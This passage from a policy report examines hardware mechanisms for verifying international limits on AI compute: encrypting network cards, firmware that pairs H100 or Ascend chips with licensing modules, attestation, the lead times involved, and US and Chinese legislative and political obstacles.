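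Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the data on each path. They assume the standard cipher AES with a 256-bit key, which processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each. They round this to 50 operations per byte, then add half as much again for a code that reveals tampering, for a total of 75. The H100 performs up to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the share needed for a path that carries B bytes per second is

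share = 75 × B ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The table applies this formula to their three paths and to one network card.

| Path | Data rate, both directions | Share of an H100's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 400-gigabit network card | 100 GB/s | 0.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

The published calculation for PCIe mistakenly shows the memory's data rate, but its result of 0.5 percent matches the correct rate of 128 GB per second.

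The estimate assumes that every path is always full, which overstates the computation that encryption needs. More seriously, it treats all operations as equal. The H100 reaches its peak only when it multiplies matrices, whereas AES mostly substitutes and combines bytes, so encryption on the accelerator itself would take a much larger share than the table shows. The percentages are more useful as a rough guide to how large a dedicated encryption circuit would have to be.

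Circuits that encrypt network traffic already exist. The AES mode that Petrie and Aarne propose can do most of its work before the data arrive, so encryption need not add much delay. Encrypting NVLink traffic is harder, because one H100 would need the encryption capacity of four or five of the fastest network cards, and a full server would need about 36. NVIDIA says its confidential mode for eight-chip Hopper servers leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted.

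If a card's circuits were too slow to authenticate every packet, it could attach genuine authentication codes to a secret random sample and meaningless codes to the rest. If 1 percent of packets carried genuine codes, a prover that altered 300 packets would have about a 5 percent chance of avoiding every genuine code. The recipients would have to check the genuine codes, and the data would no longer be confidential.

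### Operators' own network hardware

Technicians can easily replace the DGX H100's network cards, but the largest owners don't always use standard cards. Amazon puts its own Nitro cards in its NVL72 systems, which shows that cards from manufacturers other than Nvidia can work there. The Nitro cards also keep customers' virtual machines separate from one another, and a verifier's card that replaced them would have to do the same. Petrie and Aarne think cloud companies could probably replace their custom network hardware, but at considerable cost.

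It may be easier to add the verification functions to each company's existing card. Petrie and Aarne estimate that outside engineers would need 2 to 4 person-years to assess current cards, and 10 to 40 to design an open-source processor that card makers could build into future ones. A handful of companies own most of the world's accelerators, so a program would have few owners to negotiate with, but it might have to support a different card for each.

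Commercial products are starting to include similar functions. *Vera BlueField-4 STX* describes a product that NVIDIA launched in May 2026, with software that intercepts network and file traffic and can block whatever breaks a policy. The software also inspects the host's memory, but not the accelerator's, and reports to an outside security system. The product is a precedent for the technology but not for its use by a rival state, because the owner sets the policy, mainly to control AI agents.

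Huawei's servers offer fewer places to install a device. Some older Atlas training servers have documented PCIe slots. But in the CloudMatrix384, a PCIe module might have no route to the accelerators' memory, because the host processors use the Unified Bus instead. A verifier could try to replace the Qingtian card, which handles north-south traffic. There may be no equivalent card for east-west traffic, because Ascend chips appear to have their network controllers built in. A device in the Qingtian card's place would also miss everything the 384 accelerators exchange over the Unified Bus.

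### A training run across 1,000 servers

Suppose a prover trains a model on 1,000 H100 servers with 8,000 accelerators in total. Replacement network cards are well suited to detecting and limiting this run, because the servers have to exchange gradients through them. If an agreement allowed groups of at most 128 accelerators, the cards would not exchange keys among more than 16 servers, so the run could not start at its full size.

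The cards could also keep a running total of the computation behind a model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each card keeps a list of every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each has performed. It sends this list ahead of any data, and the receiving card keeps the higher number for each accelerator in its own list. Separate entries prevent double counting when results travel back and forth. At about 30 bytes per accelerator, a list for 8,000 would be 240 KB, which a 400-gigabit card can send in five microseconds.

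The weak point is that a network card cannot directly measure how many operations each accelerator performs. The count could come from the chip's own counters, which the prover might falsify, or from assuming that the chip always runs at its 8-bit peak. Under that assumption, the 8,000 accelerators would appear to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 hours. A real run in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak would need 88 hours, so this cautious assumption would overstate an honest developer's operations by a factor of five.

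A prover could also try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as new data. To prevent this, the cards would hash all incoming data and accept only data that an auditor had registered some time before. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months, so a prover that combined ten such runs to reach 10²⁷ would need about 30 months. The rule would have to cover the storage and management cards too, bringing the total to 10 cards per server, or 10,000 for the whole run. A prover could bypass them all by putting a single ordinary card in a spare slot, so the servers would also need seals.

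PCIe modules could check samples of the same run, but the verifier would need at least 2,000 modules and would have to trust the addresses the modules received. Management controllers could show that 1,000 servers were busy at the same times, which would suggest a joint run without showing what it was. Cankaya and colleagues put their gateway on the link between the cluster and the outside world, which avoids fitting a device in each server, but the gateway cannot limit which servers work together.

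### Inference within one server

A single H100 server running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about ten years to perform 10²⁴ training operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or five years in 8-bit, so one server hardly matters to an agreement that limits only training. It matters much more if the agreement also prohibits running certain models. When one server runs a model on its eight accelerators, the accelerators exchange data over NVLink, and the east-west network cards may carry no data.

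A replacement north-south card would still receive the prompts and answers. At the rate used earlier for DeepSeek's servers, the answers total only 3.7 MB per second. The card could supply the same information as a tap at the edge of the data center and also identify the server that produced each answer. Even if the card blocked this traffic, the host could give the accelerators prompts from its own drives and save the answers there.

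A PCIe module could check which model is in memory, because the weights do not change during inference. The prover would first commit to the declared weights with hashes. The module would then read random 64 KB blocks and check them against those hashes. If 300 blocks all matched, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the blocks were wrong. Those 300 blocks total 20 MB, which PCIe can transfer in less than a millisecond, although pinning them would take longer.

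Even an accurate reading would not prove that the server used the declared model. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB in 16-bit form, so an 80 GB accelerator could hold it alongside a second, undeclared model. To find the second model, the module would need access to all the memory, including blocks that the prover's software had not made available. The management controller could shut the server down if the verifier found a violation, but no device in these three places could stop the undeclared model while letting the declared one run.

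## Firmware updates that tie a chip to a module

New firmware could make an H100 depend on a module's approval, which installing a card in a spare slot cannot do by itself. After a pairing update, the accelerator would run programs only while a particular module kept sending it valid signed replies. Secure boot would then help the verifier by preventing the owner from installing firmware without the check. The board would not need modification, but the chip's maker would have to sign the new firmware.

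Several proposals use firmware to lock chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends updates that would make a smuggled accelerator shut down or slow down outside an authorized area. It presents them as an aid to export controls, not a perfect barrier. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for offline licensing. An accelerator works only while it has a valid license, a small signed file that allows a certain amount of use. The chip can check the file without an internet connection. Petrie's design has no module, but most of its parts could also be used to pair a chip with one.

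### What an H100 checks when it starts

NVIDIA publishes little about the H100's security hardware. In 2026, Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, the open parts of NVIDIA's software and their own experiments. An H100 starts roughly as follows:

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip made by Microchip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor on the H100 die.
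2. The Foundation Security Processor starts from permanent read-only memory and checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver on the host computer sends it the location and signature of the next piece of firmware. The processor checks the signature before starting that firmware.
4. The new firmware checks and loads the program that manages the rest of the chip.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the security processor finishes its own checks before the driver loads, so the owner's software has little chance to interfere with them.

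The driver installs the management program from step 4 on the host's disk, and the host supplies a copy to the accelerator, which does not keep its own. A pairing update would therefore have to cover both the firmware on the board and the firmware that comes with the driver. Otherwise, an owner might be able to remove the restriction by installing an older driver.

Every H100 also has its own private key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the die. As the chip starts, it records hashes of its firmware and settings, a process called measured boot. It can then produce an attestation report with 64 records, signed with a key that the verifier can trace to the chip's identity. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the records with the reference values that NVIDIA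 publishes for that firmware version.

Older accelerators have fewer of these features. NVIDIA has authenticated firmware since the Volta-generation V100 and later added firmware encryption and revocation. It introduced the on-die root of trust and measured boot with the H100. Even cards of the same model can differ. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* describes versions of the 80 GB A100 PCIe card and five other cards that were sold without the external security chip during a parts shortage. These versions still have secure boot and rollback protection, but they cannot attest to their firmware. A verifier could have them updated but would get no signed proof that the new firmware was running.

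### Confidential computing as a precedent

NVIDIA has already added a major security function, confidential computing, to H100s that customers owned. NVIDIA (2022) issued its first product brief for the H100 PCIe card on September 30, 2022, and H100s began shipping late that year. NVIDIA released confidential computing in early access in July 2023 and made it generally available in February 2024. To use it, owners needed recent accelerator firmware, a new driver and a host processor that supported the feature. NVIDIA has also released a protected mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s.

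These releases depended on hardware that was already in the chip. The H100 had an identity key, security processors, encryption circuits and a firewall for its memory, because NVIDIA had designed it to support confidential computing. NVIDIA had earlier tried to add a similar function to its Ampere generation with new firmware. That version could keep data secret but not code, and it could not prevent tampering with either.

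A pairing update could reuse the H100's signature checks, identity key and attestation. The chip would also have to wait for approval from an outside device and measure how much it had run since the last approval, neither of which confidential computing requires.

The H100 already has a similar feature. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in confidential mode, the chip runs no programs until attestation has succeeded and software on the host has set the chip to "ready". Pairing firmware might give the module control of that setting instead, though this is an inference from how the feature works. The firmware would also have to repeat the attestation, because confidential computing performs it only at the start of a session.

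Confidential computing is optional for owners, and the host can turn it off with a command and a reset. The Linux kernel documentation lists it among several stored settings that change the chip's behavior without a firmware update. To prevent owners from switching off the pairing requirement in the same way, NVIDIA would have to make it a fixed part of the firmware, or at least lock the setting.

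### How much outsiders can inspect

Gu and colleagues studied the H100's confidential computing in 2025 and again in 2026. Both times they found the same three obstacles: NVIDIA publishes few specifications, keeps most of the software closed, and has built a very complex system. They could not establish which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA presentation contradicts NVIDIA's patents. They also could not find out how NVIDIA updates the firmware of one of these processors.

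The complexity comes partly from adding new protections to older software. Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path between the host and the accelerator, each with its own protections, and listed a total of 44 keys for them. When they tried to read the chip's control registers from the host, the firewall hid almost all of them, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what each of these locations does.

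Gu and colleagues also recorded the commands that the driver sends to the chip's management processor. The contents were encrypted, but information about the order of the commands was not, so a malicious host could read it and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA. None of these weaknesses would let an owner load unsigned firmware.

The findings still matter for pairing, because the studies assume an attacker who controls the host, and a prover would control it too. If the module had to send a command to stop the chip, the host might discard that command. A safer design makes the chip stop unless it keeps receiving approvals. The host could block them, but that would only shut down the prover's own accelerator.

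### A pairing update, step by step

NVIDIA would first write and sign the firmware. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept for offline licensing would take about three months, and a more robust version about six. He thinks the firmware would be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some graphics cards in 2021, because it would not have to recognize different kinds of work. The firmware would include the public key of the authority that issues approvals, so NVIDIA's signature would also protect that key from changes.

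The owner would then install the update and restart the chip. To block older versions, the update would raise the minimum version number that rollback protection keeps in memory. This number can only increase.

NVIDIA already restricts some downgrades. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, servers that use its security features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. The document does not make clear whether the chip itself blocks the older versions. Inspectors would need to see the minimum version number in a signed attestation report, and Petrie notes that the maker might have to add it.

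The next step is to enroll the chip and module with each other. Petrie's design has no module, so this step is inferred. Inspectors from both sides would read the chip's identity certificate and confirm that it belonged to the accelerator in front of them. The module would create its own private key, and the treaty authority would sign a certificate naming both devices. The chip could check that certificate with the public key in its firmware, so it would not need to store anything about the individual module. Certificates would have to expire. Otherwise, a module that the prover had reported as broken could keep approving a chip.

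The enrollment should use the chip's permanent identity key. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, so an update could change that key.

Before running any programs, the chip would send the module a nonce, a random number used only once. The module would check that the prover was following the rules, then sign a reply containing the nonce, the chip's identity and an allowance of further use. An old reply would be useless because it would contain the wrong nonce. Petrie's 2024 design includes this exchange as an alternative for chips that lack suitable memory for recording used licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes it the main method for a future chip.

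In both designs, the approving authority may be far from the data center. A module in the same server could respond almost immediately, so the chip could request a new allowance every hour or even every few minutes. The messages could pass through the host because the host could not forge the module's signature.

The firmware would reduce the allowance as the chip ran and halt the chip when none was left. Petrie measures use in clock cycles, which every AI chip can count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a version in which the chip continues at reduced capacity. This would keep a customer's service running if a module failed, but it would leave a cheating prover with some computing power.

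Finally, the chip would attest to the installed firmware version. The H100 can already do this, and the verifier could repeat the check at any time. NVIDIA's usual method relies on its online services. NVIDIA also allows sites without an internet connection to run the check locally, though a local list of revoked certificates can become outdated.

### Licenses for 10,000 chips

Suppose a prover has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, and an authority licenses each chip for 30 days at a time. NVIDIA gives a top clock speed of 1,755 MHz for the PCIe version of the H100. At that speed, a license for 30 days of continuous use would cover

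30 × 86,400 × (1.755 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles

A chip that ran at its base speed of 1,125 MHz would take 47 days to use up the same license. The authority would have to sign about 333 licenses a day if their start dates were evenly spread, and a single computer could easily do that.

Preventing the reuse of licenses is harder. In Petrie's main design, each license has a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has used before. The safest place to record the highest number used is in fuses, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At one bit per license, five years of 30-day licenses would take 61 bits, and five years of daily licenses would take 1,825.

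Power cuts would use up the bits faster, because a chip in this design loses the rest of its current license when it switches off. If every server lost power once every ten days, each chip would need 183 licenses over five years. Nonces avoid this because the chip doesn't have to keep a record of old licenses, but it then needs a new approval every time it starts.

License length also determines how much work the chips could do after the authority stopped issuing new licenses. If start dates were evenly spread, chips would have half their license term left on average. The figures in the table are based on chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

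| License length | Chip-hours left across 10,000 chips | Operations those hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.6 million | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 840,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 day | 120,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 7 × 10²¹ |

Thirty-day licenses would leave a prover enough computing time for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is five times the strictest proposed training limit but only half a percent of the 10²⁷ allowed in other proposals. A prover could extend the thirty days by saving up license files. To discourage that, Petrie proposes that the authority issue more licenses only after receiving signed proof that the chip has used its earlier ones.

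A module could combine long and short licenses. The authority could give each module a 30-day license, and the module could give its chips one-hour allowances. If someone tampered with the module and it erased its key, the chips would stop within an hour. The module could also record used licenses in its own secure memory, which would avoid the shortage of fuses on the chip. If the authority stopped issuing licenses, however, the modules could still keep their chips running for up to 30 days.

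Module failures would also cause outages. With one module per server, each failure would stop eight accelerators. If 2 percent of modules failed each year, this prover would have 25 failures a year, or about one every two weeks. It would need spare modules on site and a way to enroll them without waiting days for inspectors.

Someone must also decide whose signatures a license needs. Petrie suggests that several regulators could sign each license, or that the chip could accept one signed by, say, two-thirds of them. With only two rival states, requiring both signatures would let either state shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, while requiring only one would let each state license its own chips without limit.

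### What could defeat pairing on chips already sold

NVIDIA did not design the H100 to measure its own use on behalf of a hostile outsider. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief that the chip has secure memory for its minimum firmware version, but the amount of free space is unknown. The firmware would also need a reliable counter. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks and canceling the remaining allowance if they disagree. The firmware would also have to be able to stop the arithmetic units, and every program would have to trigger the usage check, but outsiders cannot confirm either from public documents.

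A larger gap is that a chip may never receive the update. An H100 in a building without inspectors can run its old firmware until it breaks. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips, but neither condition would influence someone who had bought smuggled hardware.

NVIDIA could at least help count the missing chips. It keeps a public key for every H100, so it could compare its records with the chips that owners had enrolled. The difference would include broken and discarded chips, and it would not show where the rest were.

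An updated chip could also become vulnerable later, because the minimum version number blocks only older releases. If NVIDIA signed a version with a serious flaw, a prover could keep using it until someone raised the minimum on that chip. The short allowances described above would help, because the module could refuse to approve any chip that had not installed the fix.

Neither side could easily rule out a hidden exception in the firmware. An employee of the chipmaker could add one, as Petrie notes, and a government might order the company to do so. Attestation would confirm that the chip was running the agreed version, but not that this version was free of flaws. To gain more confidence, both sides would have to read the source code and build the firmware themselves to check that the result matched the agreed version. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of what this firmware does from the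 outside, so NVIDIA would have to reveal far more than it does now.

Physical attacks on secure boot are also possible, but Petrie expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

For future accelerators, Petrie proposes thousands of small, separate circuits that each require approval before allowing an essential operation. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. He estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100-sized die. Firmware cannot add these circuits to an existing chip, so a paired H100 would still depend on a few security processors.

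### What Huawei documents about the Ascend

Much less is public about firmware security on Huawei's accelerators. In a white paper on computing security, Huawei (2025) describes a trusted execution environment for Ascend chips, an isolated area that protects model weights and user data from a server's administrators. It also lists hardware roots of trust and remote attestation among its security technologies. Pairing would need similar functions, but the white paper's summary does not name the Ascend models that have them. Many of the 910B and 910C chips already in service may lack them.

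Huawei gives more detail about other processors in its servers. Its *Hardware RoT* explains that Kunpeng host processors and Huawei's management controllers have keys in fuses. According to the document, when a Kunpeng processor starts, it hashes the public key that comes with its firmware and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. If they match, it then checks the signatures of the remaining start-up software. These checks could help protect a verifier's software on the host, but they do not prove what firmware the accelerator is running.

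Huawei also signs its Ascend software packages. Huawei's *Signature Verification* describes a tool that the owner runs on the host computer to check a package's signature and consult a list of revoked certificates. The tool protects the owner from a package that someone else has altered, but an owner who wanted to install an altered package could skip the check. Pairing would be secure only if the chip itself also checked the signature.

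Huawei's support case *驱动和固件版本回退失败* ("driver and firmware version rollback failed", 2024) describes an attempt to return to earlier software that failed with a signature error. Huawei's solution was to install a sufficiently recent driver, change a signature setting with a command, and repeat the rollback. Some part of the system was therefore checking signatures, but the owner could change how it did so and then reinstall older firmware. If that is still possible, an owner could remove a pairing update the same way, and Huawei would have to block the route first.

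Installing a firmware update looks simple. Under the procedure in Huawei Cloud's *Upgrading the Ascend NPU Firmware*, an administrator logs in to an Atlas 800 training server, uploads Huawei's package and runs it. A fleet of 10,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need 1,250 installations, which an operator could probably automate.

A verifier would most need to know whether each Ascend chip has a unique key, whether it checks its firmware using code in permanent memory, and whether it can permanently reject old versions, but these facts remain unknown. Inspectors could learn some of this by trying to install an old firmware package and an altered one on a few test chips, but they would need Huawei's design documents for the rest. Until then, any plan for pairing Ascend chips with modules relies on the unconfirmed assumption that they resemble the H100.

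### Lead times for firmware, boards and dies

Updating firmware is the fastest of these changes because it requires no new manufacturing. The published estimates differ mainly in how much of the work they include.

| Change | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept for licensing firmware | 3 months | Petrie |
| Robust licensing firmware | 6 months | Petrie |
| Licensing firmware on new and existing chips | 12 months at best | Petrie |
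| Retrofit or firmware update in data centers | 2 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Simple addition to a circuit board | A few months | Informal industry estimate |
| New hardware-based licensing in chips | 2 to 4 years | Petrie |
| Redesign of chips to add verification | 1 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne |

The industry estimate, based on conversations with semiconductor companies, is one or two months for a firmware change and more than two years for a change to the die. The estimate for boards covers designing a small addition, such as a microcontroller, into boards not yet manufactured. It does not cover rebuilding boards already in data centers, which is slower. Changing the memory on a board could also take much longer because memory is scarce.

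Petrie's figure of 12 months is a best case for firmware without a module, and it depends on the maker's cooperation. Pairing also requires designing, testing, building and installing the modules, so Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years is more realistic. Even on hardware that NVIDIA had designed for it, confidential computing took about seven months just to go from early access to general release.

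A maker could shorten the wait by releasing the licensing firmware first and adding the modules later. It could install that firmware on new chips at the factory, so fewer unrestricted chips would enter service while engineers worked on the modules. Petrie would also keep the same license format when hardware-based licensing arrived, so that an authority could use one approval system for both generations of chips.

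## Whether vendors and governments would issue and accept the firmware

The chip's maker must agree to write and sign a pairing update before work on it can start. The owner of each server then has to install it, and a government could forbid either step. The table shows who would have to agree in the three main cases.

| Chips | Who signs | Government that could stop the signer | Who installs | Main fear |
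|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips in the United States | NVIDIA | United States | Mostly large cloud companies | China: NVIDIA signs a second version without the restrictions |
| NVIDIA chips in China | NVIDIA | United States | Chinese companies, if Beijing allows it | China: the update contains a hidden way to spy on or stop the chips |
| Ascend chips in China | Huawei | China | Chinese companies | United States: the update contains a hidden exception |

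Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, so a single American company would have to agree both to issue the firmware for those chips and to accept it. For NVIDIA chips in other countries, a third government would also have to agree.

### What NVIDIA has refused and what it has accepted

NVIDIA has publicly opposed the main function of a pairing update. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of the company's chips in 2025. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no kill switches or encrypted backdoors, and argued that both are bad ideas. It repeated the denial when it introduced its own monitoring software, according to PC Guide. A paired chip stops working when approvals stop, which most customers would call a kill switch. NVIDIA would therefore have to reverse its position before developing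 the update.

NVIDIA's position on chip tracking has already changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the rules, recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him in technical discussions that of course they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

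On November 30, 2026, while Congress was examining its export compliance, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its monitoring software. The announcement gives no start date or list of chip models, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes. NVIDIA also has not explained what would happen to a company that declined.

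Some customers will accept monitoring if it helps them buy chips. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, said it would install the monitoring software if promising to do so won export approval (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This is good evidence about companies that want more chips, but not about owners who already have enough, or about how any owner would react to firmware that could stop a chip.

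### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software needs no new accelerator firmware. The operator installs a small program on the host computer. The program reads each accelerator's temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The program cannot change the host's settings, and NVIDIA has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

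On newer chips, the agent also requests signed measurements of the firmware and settings. NVIDIA's attestation service compares these with the expected values every day, or whenever the operator asks. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and the still newer Vera Rubin, but it supports attestation only on the last two.

The H100 has the necessary key, and researchers have already used H100s to demonstrate location verification, according to Transformer. NVIDIA may therefore be able to extend attestation to Hopper, although Blackwell has more advanced verification logic, according to a company representative cited by Tom's Hardware. Until it does, a prover that controlled the host could alter the agent and send made-up readings for an H100, and the verifier would have no signature from the chip to check them against.

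The software estimates location from the time a message takes to travel between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, TechRound explains. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d = 300 × t ÷ 2 km

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays.

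This method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Voltgrid News. It can suggest which country a chip is in, but cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using the chip. A treaty verifier would need to know which building to inspect and what the chip was computing.

The method is cheap. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that a firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that introducing the system would take perhaps six months. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers at known locations, which would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year at about $25,000 per server.

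Few chips use Fleet Intelligence so far. NVIDIA counts just over 100,000, about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China by October 2025. The fleet has grown since then, so the current share must be smaller.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced it in May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 in favor of the House bill in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The act was not yet law as of December 8, 2026.

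Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed this on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his was the last approval the measure needed to join the package. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the defense bill with chip-tracking requirements in it, and the House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law.

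The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June 2026 proposal to add the measure to the House defense bill. The December wording may differ. The June text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-center chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

This requirement would reach only some of the chips already sold. An H100 that stays with its current owner in Malaysia would not need a mechanism. If the owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, the chip probably would need one. The Commerce Department could also verify and record the owner and location of chips that have already left the United States. The rules would not apply to any chip inside the United States, which has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power.

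Even a chip that the rules cover might not need new firmware, because the permitted mechanisms include on-site audits and regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Huizenga's text also does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or, for location checks, any physical change to the chip. The act could therefore produce a list of chips abroad that would be useful for a treaty, but it would not lead to a pairing update.

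Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce should have to keep this list because it could later help verify treaties. Rehman also objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a cheater could move chips before inspectors arrived.

The deadlines have also become longer. The 2025 text in the U.S. Congress allowed 180 days for the first requirement. Under the June 2026 version, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 if the act became law in December 2026. It could then take another year to assess stronger mechanisms and two more before requiring them, so they might not be required until late 2030.

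The same defense package includes two other chip bills and a license requirement for remote access to AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The license requirement could restrict who uses existing chips abroad. None of the three would change the firmware of chips already in service.

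A bill that Foster plans for 2027 is closer to pairing. He told MIT Technology Review that it would require a license to operate an advanced accelerator, and that someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. He has not yet introduced the bill, so it is unclear whether it would cover chips already sold.

### Beijing's response to the H20 and the H200

China objected to chip tracking before NVIDIA had introduced it. In 2025 China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a weakened Hopper chip made for the Chinese market. According to Tom's Hardware, the regulator worried that verification functions could give the US government a backdoor. The Decoder cites software experts who told Reuters that a chip's location can be verified without weakening its security. Even if they are right, Beijing would also have to trust the company that wrote the code.

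A treaty would give China something in return, since American chips would be subject to the same checks. The H20 dispute arose from a one-sided American plan to enforce export controls, so it is only weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a reciprocal agreement. But the dispute does suggest that China would object to an update that only reports on a chip, as well as to one that can shut it down.

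As of early December 2026, Washington still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, but NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal. The halt could reflect distrust of the chip in Beijing, but American restrictions and China's wish to rely on its own chipmakers could also have contributed.

Whatever the cause, the halt removes an incentive to accept firmware updates. Petrie suggested making the updates a condition of buying more chips, but that works only while NVIDIA has chips to sell. NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, though it has told investors to expect no revenue there. If Congress also bans Blackwell sales, Chinese owners will have even less to gain by cooperating with the company.

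### Why each side would distrust the signer

Chinese owners of H100s already run closed firmware that NVIDIA signed. If NVIDIA had wanted a backdoor, it could have hidden one there before the chips left the factory. An update would still add a risk, because it would give the chips a known stop function. In a crisis, the United States might try to use that function against thousands of accelerators at once.

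The owners could partly protect themselves by keeping the servers off the internet and refusing any later version that Chinese experts had not examined. The chip accepts firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but somebody at the site still has to install it. The remaining danger is a hidden flaw in the version that both sides approved.

China would have a different problem verifying American data centers, because NVIDIA could sign one version of the firmware for inspectors to examine and another that ignored the module. Attestation should reveal the substitution, but its certificate chain also ends with NVIDIA, which could certify a false chip or might have kept copies of the private keys it burned into real ones. Chinese inspectors could record each chip's public key during a visit to prevent NVIDIA from substituting a new identity later, but they could not rule out copied keys.

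The United States would be in a similar position with Ascend chips, and would know less about them. It would have to rely on Huawei to write the update and on a signature check whose strength outsiders cannot confirm. Huawei does not appear to have offered any outside government a way to inspect or restrict its accelerators. Chinese law or political pressure could also force the company to help conceal an exception. China might similarly fear that Washington would pressure NVIDIA.

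A bad update would affect China and the United States differently. A hidden shutdown function could disable China's NVIDIA chips within minutes. A hidden exception in the Ascend firmware would let China continue computing while the United States believed it had stopped. The United States might detect this with power meters or network taps, but China could use them to detect a shutdown only after it had happened.

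### Reviewing and rebuilding the code

Both governments could ask their own experts to read the source code. The H100's signature check doesn't interfere with this, because the review happens before NVIDIA signs anything. NVIDIA has already published the Fleet Intelligence agent's code, but that agent runs on the host and cannot change settings. Reviewers of a pairing update would need the code for the chip's security processors and its management program, much of which NVIDIA keeps secret. They could also miss a flaw designed to look like an ordinary mistake.

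The reviewers would then need to know that the chips run the code they read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. For an NVIDIA update, the two sides could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the source code and the software that compiles it.
2. Each side compiles the firmware on its own computers and calculates a hash of the result.
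3. If the hashes match, NVIDIA signs that file.
4. Inspectors compare the measurements in each chip's attestation report with the values expected for the agreed firmware.

An H100 could support all four steps without changes to its signature check. If NVIDIA encrypts part of the firmware, both sides would have to compare the files before encryption and then confirm that the encrypted file contains the same code. Step 4 would be impossible on A100s sold without the external security chip, and may be impossible on Ascend chips.

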